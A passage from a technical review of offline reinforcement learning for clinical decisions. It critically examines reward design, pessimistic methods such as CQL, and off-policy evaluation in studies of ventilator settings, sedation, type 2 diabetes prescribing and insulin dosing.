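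The DDQN often chose tidal volumes above 15 ml/kg, which is more than a litre per breath for a patient with an ideal weight of 70 kg. The usual recommendation is 4 to 8 ml/kg. Doctors rarely go above 15 ml/kg, and studies link volumes that high to lung injury and death. The DDQN also chose PEEP settings up to 15 cmH2O, which the doctors in the records seldom used. DeepVent mostly chose tidal volumes of 5 to 7.5 ml/kg and a PEEP of 0 to 5 cmH2O, and its oxygen settings were in the same ranges as the doctors'. The penalty removed some dangerous recommendations.

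### A reward that hardly counts survival

At the last step, DeepVent receives +1 if the patient survives for 90 days and −1 otherwise. Kondrup and colleagues added a smaller reward at every earlier step, based on the Apache II severity score. They left oxygen fraction and breathing rate out of the score so that the policy would not earn reward just for keeping those two values normal. The formula in the paper is

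$$r_t=\frac{A_{t+1}-A_t}{A_{\max}-A_{\min}}$$

where $A_t$ is the modified score at step $t$. A higher Apache II score means a sicker patient, as the team explains in an earlier paper, *Deep Conservative Reinforcement Learning for Personalization of Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*. The printed formula therefore rewards the policy when the patient gets worse, although the stated aim is to encourage improvement. A 2022 preprint of the DeepVent paper has the same formula. Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2024), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*, took their reward from DeepVent but reversed the sign. This suggests a misprint in the original, but the papers do not establish which sign the DeepVent code used.

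The sign matters a lot because DeepVent's discount factor gives the severity reward a large influence. DeepVent uses $\gamma = 0.75$ per four-hour step, chosen by grid search. For a patient with a full 72-hour record, the final reward comes 17 steps after the first decision, so its weight is $0.75^{17}$, or about 0.0075. The difference between survival and death is therefore worth only 0.015 at that decision. On the standard Apache II scale, the nine remaining variables add up to about 44 points, so a one-point change over the next four hours is worth 0.023.

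Early in a long record, a one-point change in severity therefore counts for more than whether the patient lives. Kondrup and colleagues call long-term survival the main objective, but its weight is only 0.18 a day before the end of the record. The discount factor is part of the goal, so a grid search that treats it as a technical setting can change what the policy is trained to achieve. CQL doesn't correct this, because its penalty depends on how often doctors chose an action, not on what the reward measures.

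### The estimated values

Kondrup and colleagues scored the policies on survival alone. Physicians' scores came directly from what happened to their patients, and the others came from fitted Q evaluation (FQE). Without discounting, a value of $V$ means that a share $(1+V)/2$ of the patients survive:

| Policy | Estimated value | Implied 90-day survival, without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.502 | 75% |
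| Imitation (behaviour cloning) | 0.572 | 79% |
| DeepVent without the severity reward | 0.729 | 86% |
| DeepVent | 0.743 | 87% |

The paper does not state the discount used for scoring. Unless most stays were very short, it is very unlikely to have been 0.75, because even a policy that saved every patient would score only 0.0075 on a 72-hour record. If the discount was close to 1, the table implies that DeepVent would cut deaths from 25% to 13% by adjusting three settings. Such a large reduction is hard to believe, as it was for the AI Clinician.

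Behaviour cloning is trained to imitate the physicians, yet it scored 0.07 higher than they did. Imitation might help a little if it smooths out their occasional mistakes, but part of the gap may come from scoring the two in different ways. DeepVent's 0.24 lead over the physicians could include the same error. Adding the severity reward raised the estimate by only 0.014, too little to show which sign the code used.

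### Values above 1 and outlier patients

To find out why the DDQN chose such extreme settings, Kondrup and colleagues looked for impossibly high value estimates. The best possible outcome, survival, scores 1, so an average estimate above 1 must be too high. They computed the average estimate at the start of ventilation for ordinary patients and for outliers, the patients with at least one measurement in the top or bottom 1% at that point. About a quarter of patients were outliers.

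The DDQN's average value, as estimated by FQE, was above 1 for ordinary patients and higher for outliers. DeepVent's average stayed below 1 and barely differed between the two groups. This fits the explanation that the DDQN chose extreme settings because it overvalued them. But the averages above 1 also show that FQE itself gives impossible values for settings with little data.

An estimate below 1 can still be too high. If DeepVent's true value were 0.5, the same as the physicians', an estimate of 0.743 would pass the test. The outliers are also a mild challenge, since a patient can qualify with one unusual sodium reading and otherwise ordinary results.

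DeepVent recommended much the same settings for outliers as for other patients, which Kondrup and colleagues count as evidence of safety. The similarity could also mean that the policy responds too little to what is unusual about a patient. A patient with very low blood oxygen, for example, may well need settings outside the usual range.

### The usual range and the right setting

A range that suits most patients may not suit a particular one. A PEEP of 5 is a common starting point, but a patient whose air sacs keep collapsing may need 10 or more. Usual practice also differs between hospitals. In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that intensive care doctors in Aachen chose a PEEP of 9 to 11 or 11 to 13, each about 28–29% of the time, so DeepVent's settings would look unusual there.

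The ranges group together settings that differ in important ways. DeepVent's lowest PEEP range includes both 0 and 5, so choosing it does not show that the policy follows the practice of starting at 5. Its highest oxygen range covers everything above 55%, which could mean 60% or pure oxygen. Some of its tidal volumes were in the 2.5 to 5 ml/kg range, which extends below the recommended minimum of 4.

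Yu and colleagues provide a better test by simulating 98 patients with equations for airflow, blood flow and gas exchange, calibrated to patients in Aachen. Unlike a simulator fitted to the training records, these "digital twins" do not repeat the records' confounding, though the equations can be wrong in other ways. They retrained the DeepVent method on 11,585 patients from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV whose ventilators controlled pressure instead of volume. The policies now chose five settings, which had 13,440 possible combinations.

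A policy met the safety limits if it kept blood oxygen pressure at 60 mmHg or more, carbon dioxide pressure at 60 mmHg or less, and peak airway pressure at 35 cmH2O or less.

| Policy | FQE value | Met all safety limits |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in the MIMIC records | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| DDQN | excluded for overestimation | 22.4% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| CQL (DeepVent's method) | 0.79 | 34.7% |
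| T-CQL (the new method) | 0.87 | 48.0% |

CQL did better than the DDQN, so pessimism helped here too. But CQL met the limits less often than the clinicians did, even though its FQE value estimate was far higher than theirs. The result does not apply directly to the original DeepVent, which chose different settings, but it shows that CQL can avoid impossible values, score well on old records and still keep fewer patients within safe limits than clinicians do.

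CQL met the limits for 34 of the 98 twins, the clinicians for 43 and T-CQL for 47. T-CQL therefore beat the clinicians by only four twins, and it failed to meet the limits in more than half of the cases.

T-CQL reads a patient's recent history through a transformer and makes the CQL penalty stronger when the network is uncertain. The strength of the penalty is

$$\alpha(s)=\alpha_0\,e^{\beta u(s)}$$

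where $u$ measures how much the output of one part of the network varies across the patient's recent time steps. The idea is reasonable, but the printed loss gives the network no reason to measure uncertainty accurately. The CQL term that $\alpha(s)$ multiplies is never negative, so training can reduce the loss by shrinking $u$ to zero, and no other term pushes it back up. Unless the code prevents this, T-CQL could end up with an ordinary CQL penalty, and its better results would come from the patient's history or from some other change.

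### When pessimism makes no difference

In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, Chang and Kuo (2026) found no advantage for CQL over a DDQN. Their policies chose the oxygen fraction and breathing rate for simulated patients every hour. The simulator finds the 100 moments in the MIMIC-IV records most similar to the patient's current state, keeps those where doctors chose the same settings as the policy, and predicts the next state from what followed. If none remain, it labels the action anomalous and stops.

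Among 100 severely ill simulated patients, CQL and the DDQN each took an anomalous action for 5%. When trained on records from a separate group of hospitals, each did so for 7%. These are too few events to rule out that CQL is considerably safer or less safe than the DDQN. The grid was also small, and all the algorithms used the same training settings, so CQL may not have had a suitable $\alpha$.

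The simulated physicians took an anomalous action in only 2% of cases, even though the stays were much longer. They took about one per 4,700 hours, compared with one per 330 hours for CQL and one per 310 for the DDQN. Both learned policies therefore took anomalous actions far more often than the percentages suggest.

Their apparent benefits are also doubtful. CQL brought 95% of the severely ill patients to the guideline criteria for removing the breathing tube, compared with 39% for the physicians. One criterion is an oxygen fraction of 50% or less, which the policy controls directly. The result therefore depends on the simulator correctly predicting that patients stay stable on less oxygen, and its only patient data are heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, age and sex.

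### A filter that can switch itself off

Eghbali and colleagues handled rare settings differently. Their method, ConformalDQN, uses the same 343-action grid as DeepVent but adds a filter to a DDQN. A second network estimates how likely doctors are to choose each setting. Using 2,927 patients kept out of training, the researchers found the probability cut-off that would let through the doctors' actual choice in 85% of cases. The policy picks the setting with the highest Q-value among those that pass.

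This resembles BCQ, which also forbids actions that are unlikely in the records. Unlike BCQ, it finds its cut-off with conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees the doctors' choice will pass about 85% of the time for new patients like those in the calibration group. That figure is an average over all patients, so the filter could let through the doctors' choice for 90% of ordinary patients and only 50% of rare ones. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the other settings that pass are safe.

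Sometimes no setting passes the filter. If the cut-off is 2%, a few settings might pass for an ordinary patient, but for a very unusual one the network might spread its probability over all 343 settings, giving each about 0.3%. ConformalDQN then ignores the filter and picks the setting with the highest Q-value, as an ordinary DDQN would. The protection can therefore disappear for the patients who are least like those in the records. BCQ avoids this because its cut-off is relative to the most common action, which always passes. ConformalDQN could instead make no recommendation and leave the decision to the doctor.

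ConformalDQN scored 0.639 in FQE, compared with 0.581 for CQL and 0.491 for physicians. Eghbali and colleagues convert these values to 90-day survival rates of 84%, 82% and 75%. Given the results on the digital twins, such estimates are weak evidence that patients would be safer.

### Turning a range back into a number

A policy like DeepVent recommends a range, but a ventilator must be set to a single value, so someone has to choose one within that range. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this choice matters, using records of 12,572 patients from three databases in Europe and the United States.

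Their policies controlled six settings. Dividing these into ranges produced 26,880 combinations, but only 1,870 occurred in the records, so the researchers removed the rest. A policy therefore can't choose a combination that no doctor in the records used, but it can choose one for any patient even if it was used only once.

Yousuf and colleagues also trained a version of implicit Q-learning (IQL) that chooses exact numbers directly. They used a model of the recorded pairs of patient state and setting to measure how closely its choices resembled the records. The score is an average log-likelihood, with lower values meaning less resemblance. They then put the policy's numbers into ranges and turned the ranges back into numbers in several ways.

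| How the final number was chosen | Familiarity score |
|---|---|
| Directly by the policy | −0.38 |
| Most common value in the range | −35.99 |
| Random value near the most common one | −262.21 |
| Mean value of the range | −618.84 |
| Random value from anywhere in the range | −2,452.91 |

The policy was the same each time, so the conversion alone made its choices unfamiliar. FQE either greatly overestimated the results or did not converge, except when the researchers used the most common value. A policy can therefore satisfy a pessimistic method during training and still lead to poorly supported settings at the bedside.

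Some of this shift is probably harmless. Doctors tend to choose round numbers, so an oxygen fraction of 43.7% may be rare in the records although it hardly differs from 45%. A wide range such as "above 55%" is more worrying. Yousuf and colleagues expect doctors to use their judgement within a range, but warn that showing them a range could bias them towards a poor choice.

They also show why overall distributions are a poor test of similarity to doctors. In a plot of tidal volumes, the learned policies' choices looked much like the clinicians'. But when the researchers took into account the patient and the other settings, the familiarity score for tidal volume was −11.77 for IQL and −167.77 for EDAC, a method that lowers Q-values where several networks disagree. DeepVent's safety claim rests on plots of overall distributions.

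The estimated values rose as the policies moved away from the records. IQL had an estimated value of −6.90 and a familiarity score of −0.38, CQL had −5.42 and −28.53, and EDAC had −3.02 and −38.13. The clinicians' value was −8.83. EDAC may have found better treatments, but overestimation would produce the same pattern. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that FQE can overestimate the value of a policy that moves far from the data. They think doctors are most likely to accept IQL.

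The team wrote in 2025 that a study in hospitals in Germany, Spain and Poland was due to start later that year. Their published results all come from old records.

### What else a ventilator policy should count

Survival depends on much besides the ventilator, including the disease that put the patient on it, and a patient can survive with damaged lungs. Yousuf and colleagues therefore rewarded keeping measurements such as blood oxygen and acidity within safe ranges, together with ventilator-free days. A patient who spends 6 of the first 28 days on a ventilator and survives has 22 ventilator-free days.

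They compared this reward with one that added ±100 for survival or death to the safe-range reward. The correlation between a stay's average Q-value and its safe-range reward was 0.37 with ventilator-free days but only 0.04 with the mortality reward, because the large final reward outweighed the measurements. In Chang and Kuo's simulator, raising the final reward from 10 to 100 likewise led to more anomalous actions and fewer patients who met the criteria for removing the tube.

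Ventilator-free days also leave something out, because a patient who dies on the ventilator and one who is still alive on it after 28 days both get zero. The reward also subtracts 1 for each hour and adds back up to 1 for safe measurements. If the safe-range reward averages 0.7, the net reward is −0.3 per hour. At the study's discount of 0.99 per hour, a patient who dies after 10 hours has a total of −2.9 and one who survives 28 days of ventilation has −30, so the printed reward is higher for the early death. It would still be higher, at −9.6, if every measurement of the dying patient were out of range.

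In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, Hassouni and colleagues (2024) use a reward that is a weighted sum of an intermediate and a final part, according to an appendix, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*. To deal with the choice of reward, their "cross off-policy evaluation" scores each policy under different weightings, which can expose a policy that looks good only under the weighting used to train it. They also restrict the actions a policy may recommend.

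*Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* subtracts the Q-value of the doctor's action from that of the policy's action to find decisions where doctors might improve. The difference is larger at low PEEP and oxygen levels, which the paper interprets as possible room for improvement. But a policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value can never score below the doctor on this measure, and a large difference may be an overestimate. Varying the weights on the two parts of the reward also cannot reveal a harm that neither part measures.

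### Pain relief with and without survival

In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained two policies for sedation and pain relief that differed only in their goal. They trained one only to reduce reported pain, and the other also to prevent deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Every hour, each policy chose doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. The data came from 47,144 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV, a fifth of which they kept for testing.

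For a stay of $T$ hours, the reward at each hour is

$$r_t=-w_{\text{pain}}\frac{1}{T}\frac{\text{pain}_t}{\text{pain}_{\max}}-w_{\text{death}}\,[\text{last hour and patient died}]$$

The bracket equals 1 at the last hour if the patient died, and 0 otherwise. The death weight $w_{\text{death}}$ is 0 for the pain-only policy and ten times the pain weight for the other policy.

Both policies used the same two forms of pessimism. The algorithm, which follows a method called TD3+BC, trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their estimates as the target. It then trains the policy $\pi$ to minimise

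$$-\lambda Q(s,\pi(s))+\lVert\pi(s)-a\rVert^2$$

where $a$ is the dose the doctors gave. The first part favours doses with high estimated value, and the second penalises distance from the doctors' doses. The factor $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A recurrent network summarises the patient's history, because a single hour of measurements leaves out too much.

As the number and severity of patients' other illnesses increased, the pain-only policy gave more opioids and less propofol relative to the doctors' doses. The policy whose reward also included survival did the opposite. Romero-Hernández and Camara note that the second policy's lower opioid doses for one very ill patient match guidelines for frail patients.

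Pessimism could not have made up for the missing goal. Suppose the records contain many examples of two treatments. With heavy opioid use, average pain is 0.3 of the maximum and 12% of patients die. With lighter use, pain is 0.4 and 8% die. Ignoring discounting, the pain-only policy values heavy use at −0.3 and lighter use at −0.4, so it picks heavy use. With a death weight of 10, the values become −1.5 and −1.2, so the policy that also counts deaths picks lighter use. Since both treatments are common in the records, a penalty for sparse data would barely affect either choice. More records would only reduce the uncertainty in the pain-only policy's value estimates.

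Reported pain is an incomplete measure even of pain, because a patient too deeply sedated to report any may appear comfortable. A policy rewarded only for reducing reported pain can therefore earn more reward by sedating more.

Romero-Hernández and Camara then measured how closely the doctors' doses agreed with each policy in the test stays. Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less pain. Closer agreement with the pain-only policy was also associated with higher mortality (rank correlation 0.119), while closer agreement with the policy that valued survival was associated with lower mortality (−0.316).

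Like the AI Clinician's dose-gap curve, these correlations could come from differences in how ill the patients were, so they do not show that following the second policy would save lives. The policy trained to improve survival differed more from the doctors' usual doses when patients had more other illnesses. Its doses therefore matched the doctors' more often for healthier patients, who were less likely to die anyway.

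The test stays also came from the same hospital as the training stays, so any confounding that shaped the second policy would probably favour it in the test too. Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge this problem and call their findings preliminary. They plan further evaluation with causal models, data from several hospitals and eventually doctors using the system.

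## Type 2 diabetes: how much conservatism to apply

In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to insulin and blood sugar stays too high, which over years damages the heart, kidneys, eyes and nerves. Doctors leave the prescription unchanged at most visits, and a pessimistic method will tend to do the same, even for patients who need more treatment. Nambiar and colleagues measured this effect in Singapore and tried two ways of weakening it.

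### Thirteen options and four rules

Their records cover 1,302,461 visits by 71,863 patients, about 18 visits each. At every visit, the policy can keep the current treatment, raise a dose, lower a dose, or start a drug from one of ten classes. The reward depends on the patient's condition at the next visit:

$$r=[\text{HbA1c}\le 7\%]-2\,[\text{hypoglycaemia}]-4\,[\text{complication or death}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, is the main risk of treating too aggressively.

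Four rules limit which drugs the policy may start. It may not start metformin in a patient whose kidney filtration rate (eGFR) is below 30, an SGLT2 inhibitor if eGFR is below 45, a GLP-1 drug in a patient with pancreatitis, or a sulphonylurea in a patient over 70. The rules apply only to new drugs, so the policy could raise the metformin dose of a patient with failing kidneys without breaking them. The thresholds are also open to revision. A study from Qatar, *Prescribing trends of cardioprotective medications among patients with diabetes and ASCVD*, uses an eGFR below 30, not 45, as the contraindication for SGLT2 inhibitors.

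### Closer to the doctors than DDQN

Nambiar and colleagues trained a double deep Q-network (DDQN) without a penalty and conservative Q-learning (CQL) at several penalty strengths $\alpha$. The table gives averages over three runs, each with a different split of the patients.

| Policy | Concordance with doctors | Intensified treatment when HbA1c was above 7% | Followed the age rule | WIS score (± standard deviation) |
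|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | 98.1% | −6.74 ± 3.55 |
| CQL, α = 1 | 62.5% | 37.8% | 98.7% | 3.65 ± 0.98 |
| CQL, α = 0.5 | 64.3% | 39.9% | 98.9% | 3.58 ± 0.82 |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 50.7% | 57.5% | 98.4% | 5.53 ± 1.02 |
| CQL, resampled data | 41.3% | 76.1% | 93.1% | 5.72 ± 0.39 |
| DDQN | 1.5% | 97.5% | 93.1% | −3.06 ± 1.58 |

The DDQN's recommendations almost never matched the doctors' decisions, and it recommended intensifying treatment for nearly everyone above the target. Its compliance with the four rules ranged from 88.1% to 94.3%, compared with 98.7% to 99.7% for CQL at full strength. The DDQN did worst on SGLT2 inhibitors, which it recommended starting in about one in eight visits where the patient's kidney function ruled them out.

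CQL's recommendations still broke the rules. Per 1,000 visits by patients over 70, it recommended starting a sulphonylurea about 13 times, compared with 19 for the doctors. Per 1,000 visits by patients with an eGFR below 30, it recommended starting metformin about 7 times, compared with 4 for the doctors. The rules are not built into CQL, so its recommendations follow them only as far as the doctors' habits and the reward lead it to.

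The concordance of 62.5% is less impressive than it looks, because doctors chose "no change" at 64.0% of all visits. A program that always recommended "no change" would agree with the doctors slightly more often than CQL at full strength, and would never break a rule.

### How the penalty favours "no change"

Clinical inertia is the failure to step up treatment when a patient needs it. In visits where HbA1c was above 7%, the Singapore doctors intensified treatment in 40.3% of cases, left it unchanged in 51.2% and reduced it in 8.5%. CQL at full strength intensified it in 37.8% of these visits, slightly less often than the doctors did.

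The way the researchers divided up the actions makes this worse. "No change" is a single action, but intensification is split among eleven: a higher dose or any of ten new drug classes. Suppose each of the eleven has an equal share of the 40.3%, or about 3.7%, and CQL's penalty samples all 13 actions equally. In the simple table version of CQL, the values then change as follows:

$$\text{no change: } -\alpha\left(\frac{0.077}{0.512}-1\right)=+0.85\alpha,\qquad \text{each intensification: } -\alpha\left(\frac{0.077}{0.037}-1\right)\approx-1.1\alpha$$

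At $\alpha = 1$, "no change" gains an advantage of nearly 2 points over every way of intensifying treatment, while reaching the blood sugar target earns only 1 point per visit. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the advantage is about 0.2 points. The results fit this arithmetic, though a neural network won't follow it exactly. Halving $\alpha$ to 0.5 hardly changed the policy, whereas lowering it to 0.1 raised intensification to 57.5% and reduced compliance with the age rule by only 0.3 percentage points. Nambiar and colleagues didn't test any values between 0.1 and 0.5.

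The "appropriate intensification rate" counts every patient with an HbA1c above 7% as needing more treatment, and the DDQN scored highest on it by intensifying treatment almost indiscriminately. But more intensification is not always better. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the 7% target for frailty, life expectancy and the risk of hypoglycaemia. For a frail 85-year-old at 7.4%, leaving the treatment alone may well be right.

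### Resampling the rare prescriptions

"No change" outnumbers the rarest option by 6,400 to 1. Nambiar and colleagues argue that lowering $\alpha$ may not be enough with such an imbalance, so they also changed the training data. They drew visits at random, separately for each action, to include fewer visits with common actions and more copies of visits with rare ones. If $w_a$ is the factor by which action $a$'s share of the data changes, CQL sees a new behaviour policy:

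$$\hat\beta(a|s)=\frac{w_a\,\beta(a|s)}{\sum_b w_b\,\beta(b|s)}$$

The paper gives only the numerator, which has to be normalised so that the probabilities add up to 1. The resampling changes how common an action appears in a given state, and therefore how heavily CQL penalises it, but not what tends to happen after the action is taken in that state.

The most aggressive resampling makes every action appear equally often. The share of "no change" shrinks to 12% of its original value, and the share of the rarest action grows by a factor of 776. Only about 77 visits in the training data have that action, so each of those visits is repeated hundreds of times. The copies add no evidence, but CQL treats the action as if it were well supported.

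In the earlier dosing example, equal resampling would turn 400 low doses, 90 medium doses and 2 high doses into 164 of each. If the penalty again samples the three doses equally, it is zero for all of them. The high dose then keeps its false value of 1.00, which comes from two lucky patients, and the policy picks it. The diabetes data have many states, so the penalty would not disappear everywhere, but resampling weakens it most for the actions with the least evidence.

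The resampled policy intensified treatment in 76.1% of visits where the patient was above the target, but its compliance with the age rule fell to 93.1%, the same as the DDQN's. It recommended starting a sulphonylurea in about 69 of every 1,000 visits by patients over 70, five times as often as CQL at full strength. Its compliance with the other three rules was between 97.3% and 99.9%.

Most of the change came from removing "no change" visits. Copying rare actions without removing common ones gave an intensification rate of 40.8%. Removing common ones without copying rare ones gave 73.5% at the strongest setting, with a concordance of 36.6%. The paper's main table instead pairs the 73.5% with a concordance of 43.6%, which its sensitivity analysis lists under a milder setting with an intensification rate of 60.9%. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 looks like the better trade-off, since it produced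 about half the increase of full resampling and kept compliance close to the original level.

### Filtering out forbidden prescriptions

To enforce the rules, Nambiar and colleagues use the separate filtering step mentioned earlier:

$$\pi_{\text{filtered}}(s)=\arg\max_{a\in A_F(s)}Q(s,a)$$

where $A_F(s)$ is the set of permitted actions. Compliance with the four rules is then 100% for any policy, as long as the patient's measurements are correct.

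They also prove a bound on how much the filter can cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the unfiltered policy ever recommends something forbidden to a patient. Then

$$V(\pi^*_{\text{permitted}})-V(\pi_{\text{filtered}})\;\le\;\big[V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)\big]+\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\,p$$

The left side is how far the filtered policy falls short of the best policy that obeys the rules. The bracket on the right is how far the unfiltered policy falls short of the best policy without rules. The paper's version sums $p$ over visits, which its proof doesn't require. If a policy rarely breaks the rules, the last term is small, which is an argument for filtering a CQL policy instead of a DDQN policy.

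The bound is loose in practice. The reward for one visit ranges from −6 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $p$ = 5%, the last term is 70 × 0.05 = 3.5, which is more than the gap between the WIS scores of any two CQL policies in the table. The size of the bracketed term is also unknown, so a policy can satisfy the bound and still be poor.

After filtering, the DDQN's recommendations followed all four rules but matched the doctors' choices in only 1.6% of visits. The DDQN still recommended intensifying treatment in 97.1% of visits where the patient was above the target.

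For the fully resampled policy, the reported intensification rate fell from 76.1% to 68.5% with the filter, but the filter may not be the only cause. At two of the undersampling settings, the rate rose slightly. Applying the filter to the same policy can't raise the rate, because every action it blocks already counts as intensification, so the filtered results probably come from different trained networks.

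### From WIS scores to patients' health

Nambiar and colleagues conclude from the weighted importance sampling (WIS) scores that CQL would substantially improve patients' health. They interpret CQL's positive score to mean that its recommendations "are not expected to lead to complications and/or mortality on average". That doesn't follow from the reward, because a patient who meets the blood sugar target after each of eight visits and has one complication still scores 8 − 4 = 4, before discounting.

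The doctors' score of −6.74 is also hard to interpret. The records already contain the outcomes of the doctors' decisions, so a plain average would have been enough. For the sake of a fair comparison, the researchers instead softened and reweighted the doctors' policy like the others. If the softened policy repeats each recorded action with probability 0.99, a patient's weight is

$$\rho_i=\prod_t\frac{0.99}{\beta(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t})}$$

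Patients with unusual prescriptions get larger weights. A single decision with an estimated probability of 1% instead of 64% makes a patient count 64 times as much. Such patients are probably sicker than average, which could explain much of the negative score and of CQL's apparent lead over the doctors.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran a check that would have helped here. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, they estimated mortality under the clinicians' own policy at 6.2%, which matched the actual rate.

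The scores are noisy and give little support to the claim that resampling outperforms tuning $\alpha$. Full resampling scored 5.72 and CQL with $\alpha = 0.1$ scored 5.53, a gap much smaller than the CQL score's standard deviation of 1.02. With the filter, resampling scored lower than CQL, 4.67 to 5.50.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) cites the 6,400:1 imbalance as a reason to distrust importance sampling even before considering confounding. In Rhee's own stroke data, the imbalance was only 35:1, yet the effective sample size was 0.21% of the number of patients.

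The second half of the Singapore study applied the same methods to 18,923 intensive care stays for sepsis from MIMIC-III. The imbalance was much milder: 27.1% of decisions used the most common dose combination and 1.9% used the rarest. Full resampling lowered concordance from 30.1% to 25.3% and raised the WIS score from 0.175 (SD 0.018) to 0.210 (SD 0.035). The doctors scored 0.095, which would mean 45% of patients died on a scale where survival is 1 and death is −1, unless discounting shrank the score considerably.

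Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, tested this kind of reweighting on sepsis records by checking whether it makes patients who received different treatments look alike, as it should. They conclude that either existing sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or the available balance tests are too noisy for such long treatments. In either case, the studies' results cannot be called statistically robust.

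### Other answers to the same trade-off

Rhee's study shows why a policy that departs from doctors' decisions should not be assumed to improve on them. It used CQL to choose among six drug strategies for preventing further strokes in 44,894 Korean patients. With disability after one year as the outcome, fitted Q evaluation (FQE) estimated that the policy outperformed the doctors by 0.0133 (p = 0.001), on a scale where one grade of disability is 0.167. When Rhee subtracted from each outcome the disability that a model predicted from pre-treatment data, the advantage disappeared (−0.0004).

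In principle, this subtraction should lower both policies' values equally. Instead, it changed the difference between them, which suggests that the value model did not fully account for how ill the patients were. Doctors in these hospitals already followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement, so the result doesn't show that pessimism prevented one. About 6% of the policy's choices broke prescribing rules before a filter corrected them.

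Singh and colleagues, at the company Altitude, give extra weight to decisions by more capable clinicians, whereas resampling by rarity gives extra weight to every uncommon prescription, good or bad. On simulated diabetes patients, their method did 15 percentage points better on their measure of bringing blood sugar under control than both the recorded behaviour and offline learning with equal weights. Equal weighting did worse than the recorded behaviour. With real patients, someone would first have to measure clinicians' skill, and a doctor with healthier patients could easily look more skilled.

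The trade-off can be avoided. When Yan and colleagues added a guardian to CQL for sepsis, it raised both agreement with clinicians and their measure of stepping up treatment, although that measure is doubtful. *ALPACA* (2026), a simulator for Alzheimer's medication, uses a learned model of the disease because staying close to past prescriptions limits what a policy can discover.

Lee and colleagues vary how much their policy defers to clinicians depending on the kind of patient. The policy decides each day whether a hospital patient with breathing trouble should receive a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. They banned rare actions, penalized uncertainty, and left the decision to the clinicians wherever it seemed to make little difference to survival. Of 60 patient states, the policy deferred in 36, recommended the clinicians' usual choice in 22 and recommended the other choice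 in only 2. Among patients who passed through those two states, WIS estimated mortality at 2.2% under the policy and 3.8% under the clinicians, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points. With only two disagreements, doctors could review each one and perhaps test it in a trial.

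## Insulin dosing: a trial on virtual patients and the few trials on real ones

A nurse in intensive care may measure a patient's blood glucose three times in one hour and then not at all for the next four. Standard offline methods require a state, an action and a next state at regular steps, so researchers usually divide the records into equal blocks of time, called binning, and reduce each block to one set of measurements and one dose. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) found that binning can reverse cause and effect. They then tested the resulting policies on virtual patients, where they could compare predicted results with actual ones.

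### How a block reverses cause and effect

The simplest form of binning pairs the average measurements in a block with the dose in that block. Some of those measurements were taken after the dose changed, so the state contains information that the doctor did not yet have. The recommended remedy, which creates another problem, is to pair each dose with the measurements from the previous block.

Suppose a patient on an insulin infusion has the following record. Normal glucose is roughly 4 to 10 mmol/L.

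| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Glucose is 7.4, with insulin running at 2 units per hour |
| 10:40 | Glucose is 14.0 |
| 10:54 | The nurse raises insulin to 5 units per hour |
| 11:40 | Glucose is 12.0 |
| 13:00 | Glucose is 8.0 |

With two-hour blocks, the learner sees this instead:

| Decision time | Glucose in the previous block | Insulin in this block | Glucose in this block |
|---|---|---|---|
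| 10:00 | 7.4 | 3.65 | 13.0 |
| 12:00 | 13.0 | 5.00 | 8.0 |

The nurse raised the insulin because glucose had reached 14. In the binned table, insulin goes up while glucose is normal, and glucose then nearly doubles. A program that learns from many such rows may infer that extra insulin raises glucose. The rate of 3.65 units per hour is also an artefact, an average of two rates that the patient received.

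Low readings cause the same problem. If a nurse stops the infusion eight minutes after a reading of 3.4, the table can show the insulin stopping before the low glucose. Averaging can also hide a low reading, since 3.2 and 8.8 in the same block become a normal 6.0.

Frost and colleagues looked for these reversals in 12,238 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV. They found 39,342 cases where a reading above 10 led to an increase in insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 where a reading below 3.9 led to insulin being reduced or stopped, with a median delay of 8 minutes. In more than 70% of these cases, the reading and the insulin change fell within a single block, which reverses their order, and the share grew with block length. Simple arithmetic gives similar figures, since a 14-minute gap that starts at a random time has a 77% chance of falling inside a one-hour block and a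 94% chance for a four-hour block.

The count probably overstates the harm. If a patient's glucose was already high in the previous block, the table still shows high glucose before the increase in insulin, so the learner learns roughly the right relationship between the two.

### The trial on virtual patients

Frost and colleagues used the UVA/Padova simulator to test how much this matters for treatment. The simulator is a set of equations for how glucose responds to food and insulin in type 1 diabetes, where the body makes little or no insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it as a substitute for animal studies of automatic insulin delivery. Of the 30 virtual patients (ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children), 18 were used for training, six for tuning and six for the final test.

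A policy trained by trial and error in the simulator stood in for the clinician. The researchers chose a version that performed at 70–80% of its best level, which left room for improvement. The time between its decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours. They made four datasets from its records: one with the original timings, one with a separate decision every ten minutes, one with two-hour blocks and one with four-hour blocks. They trained behaviour cloning, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL) on each.

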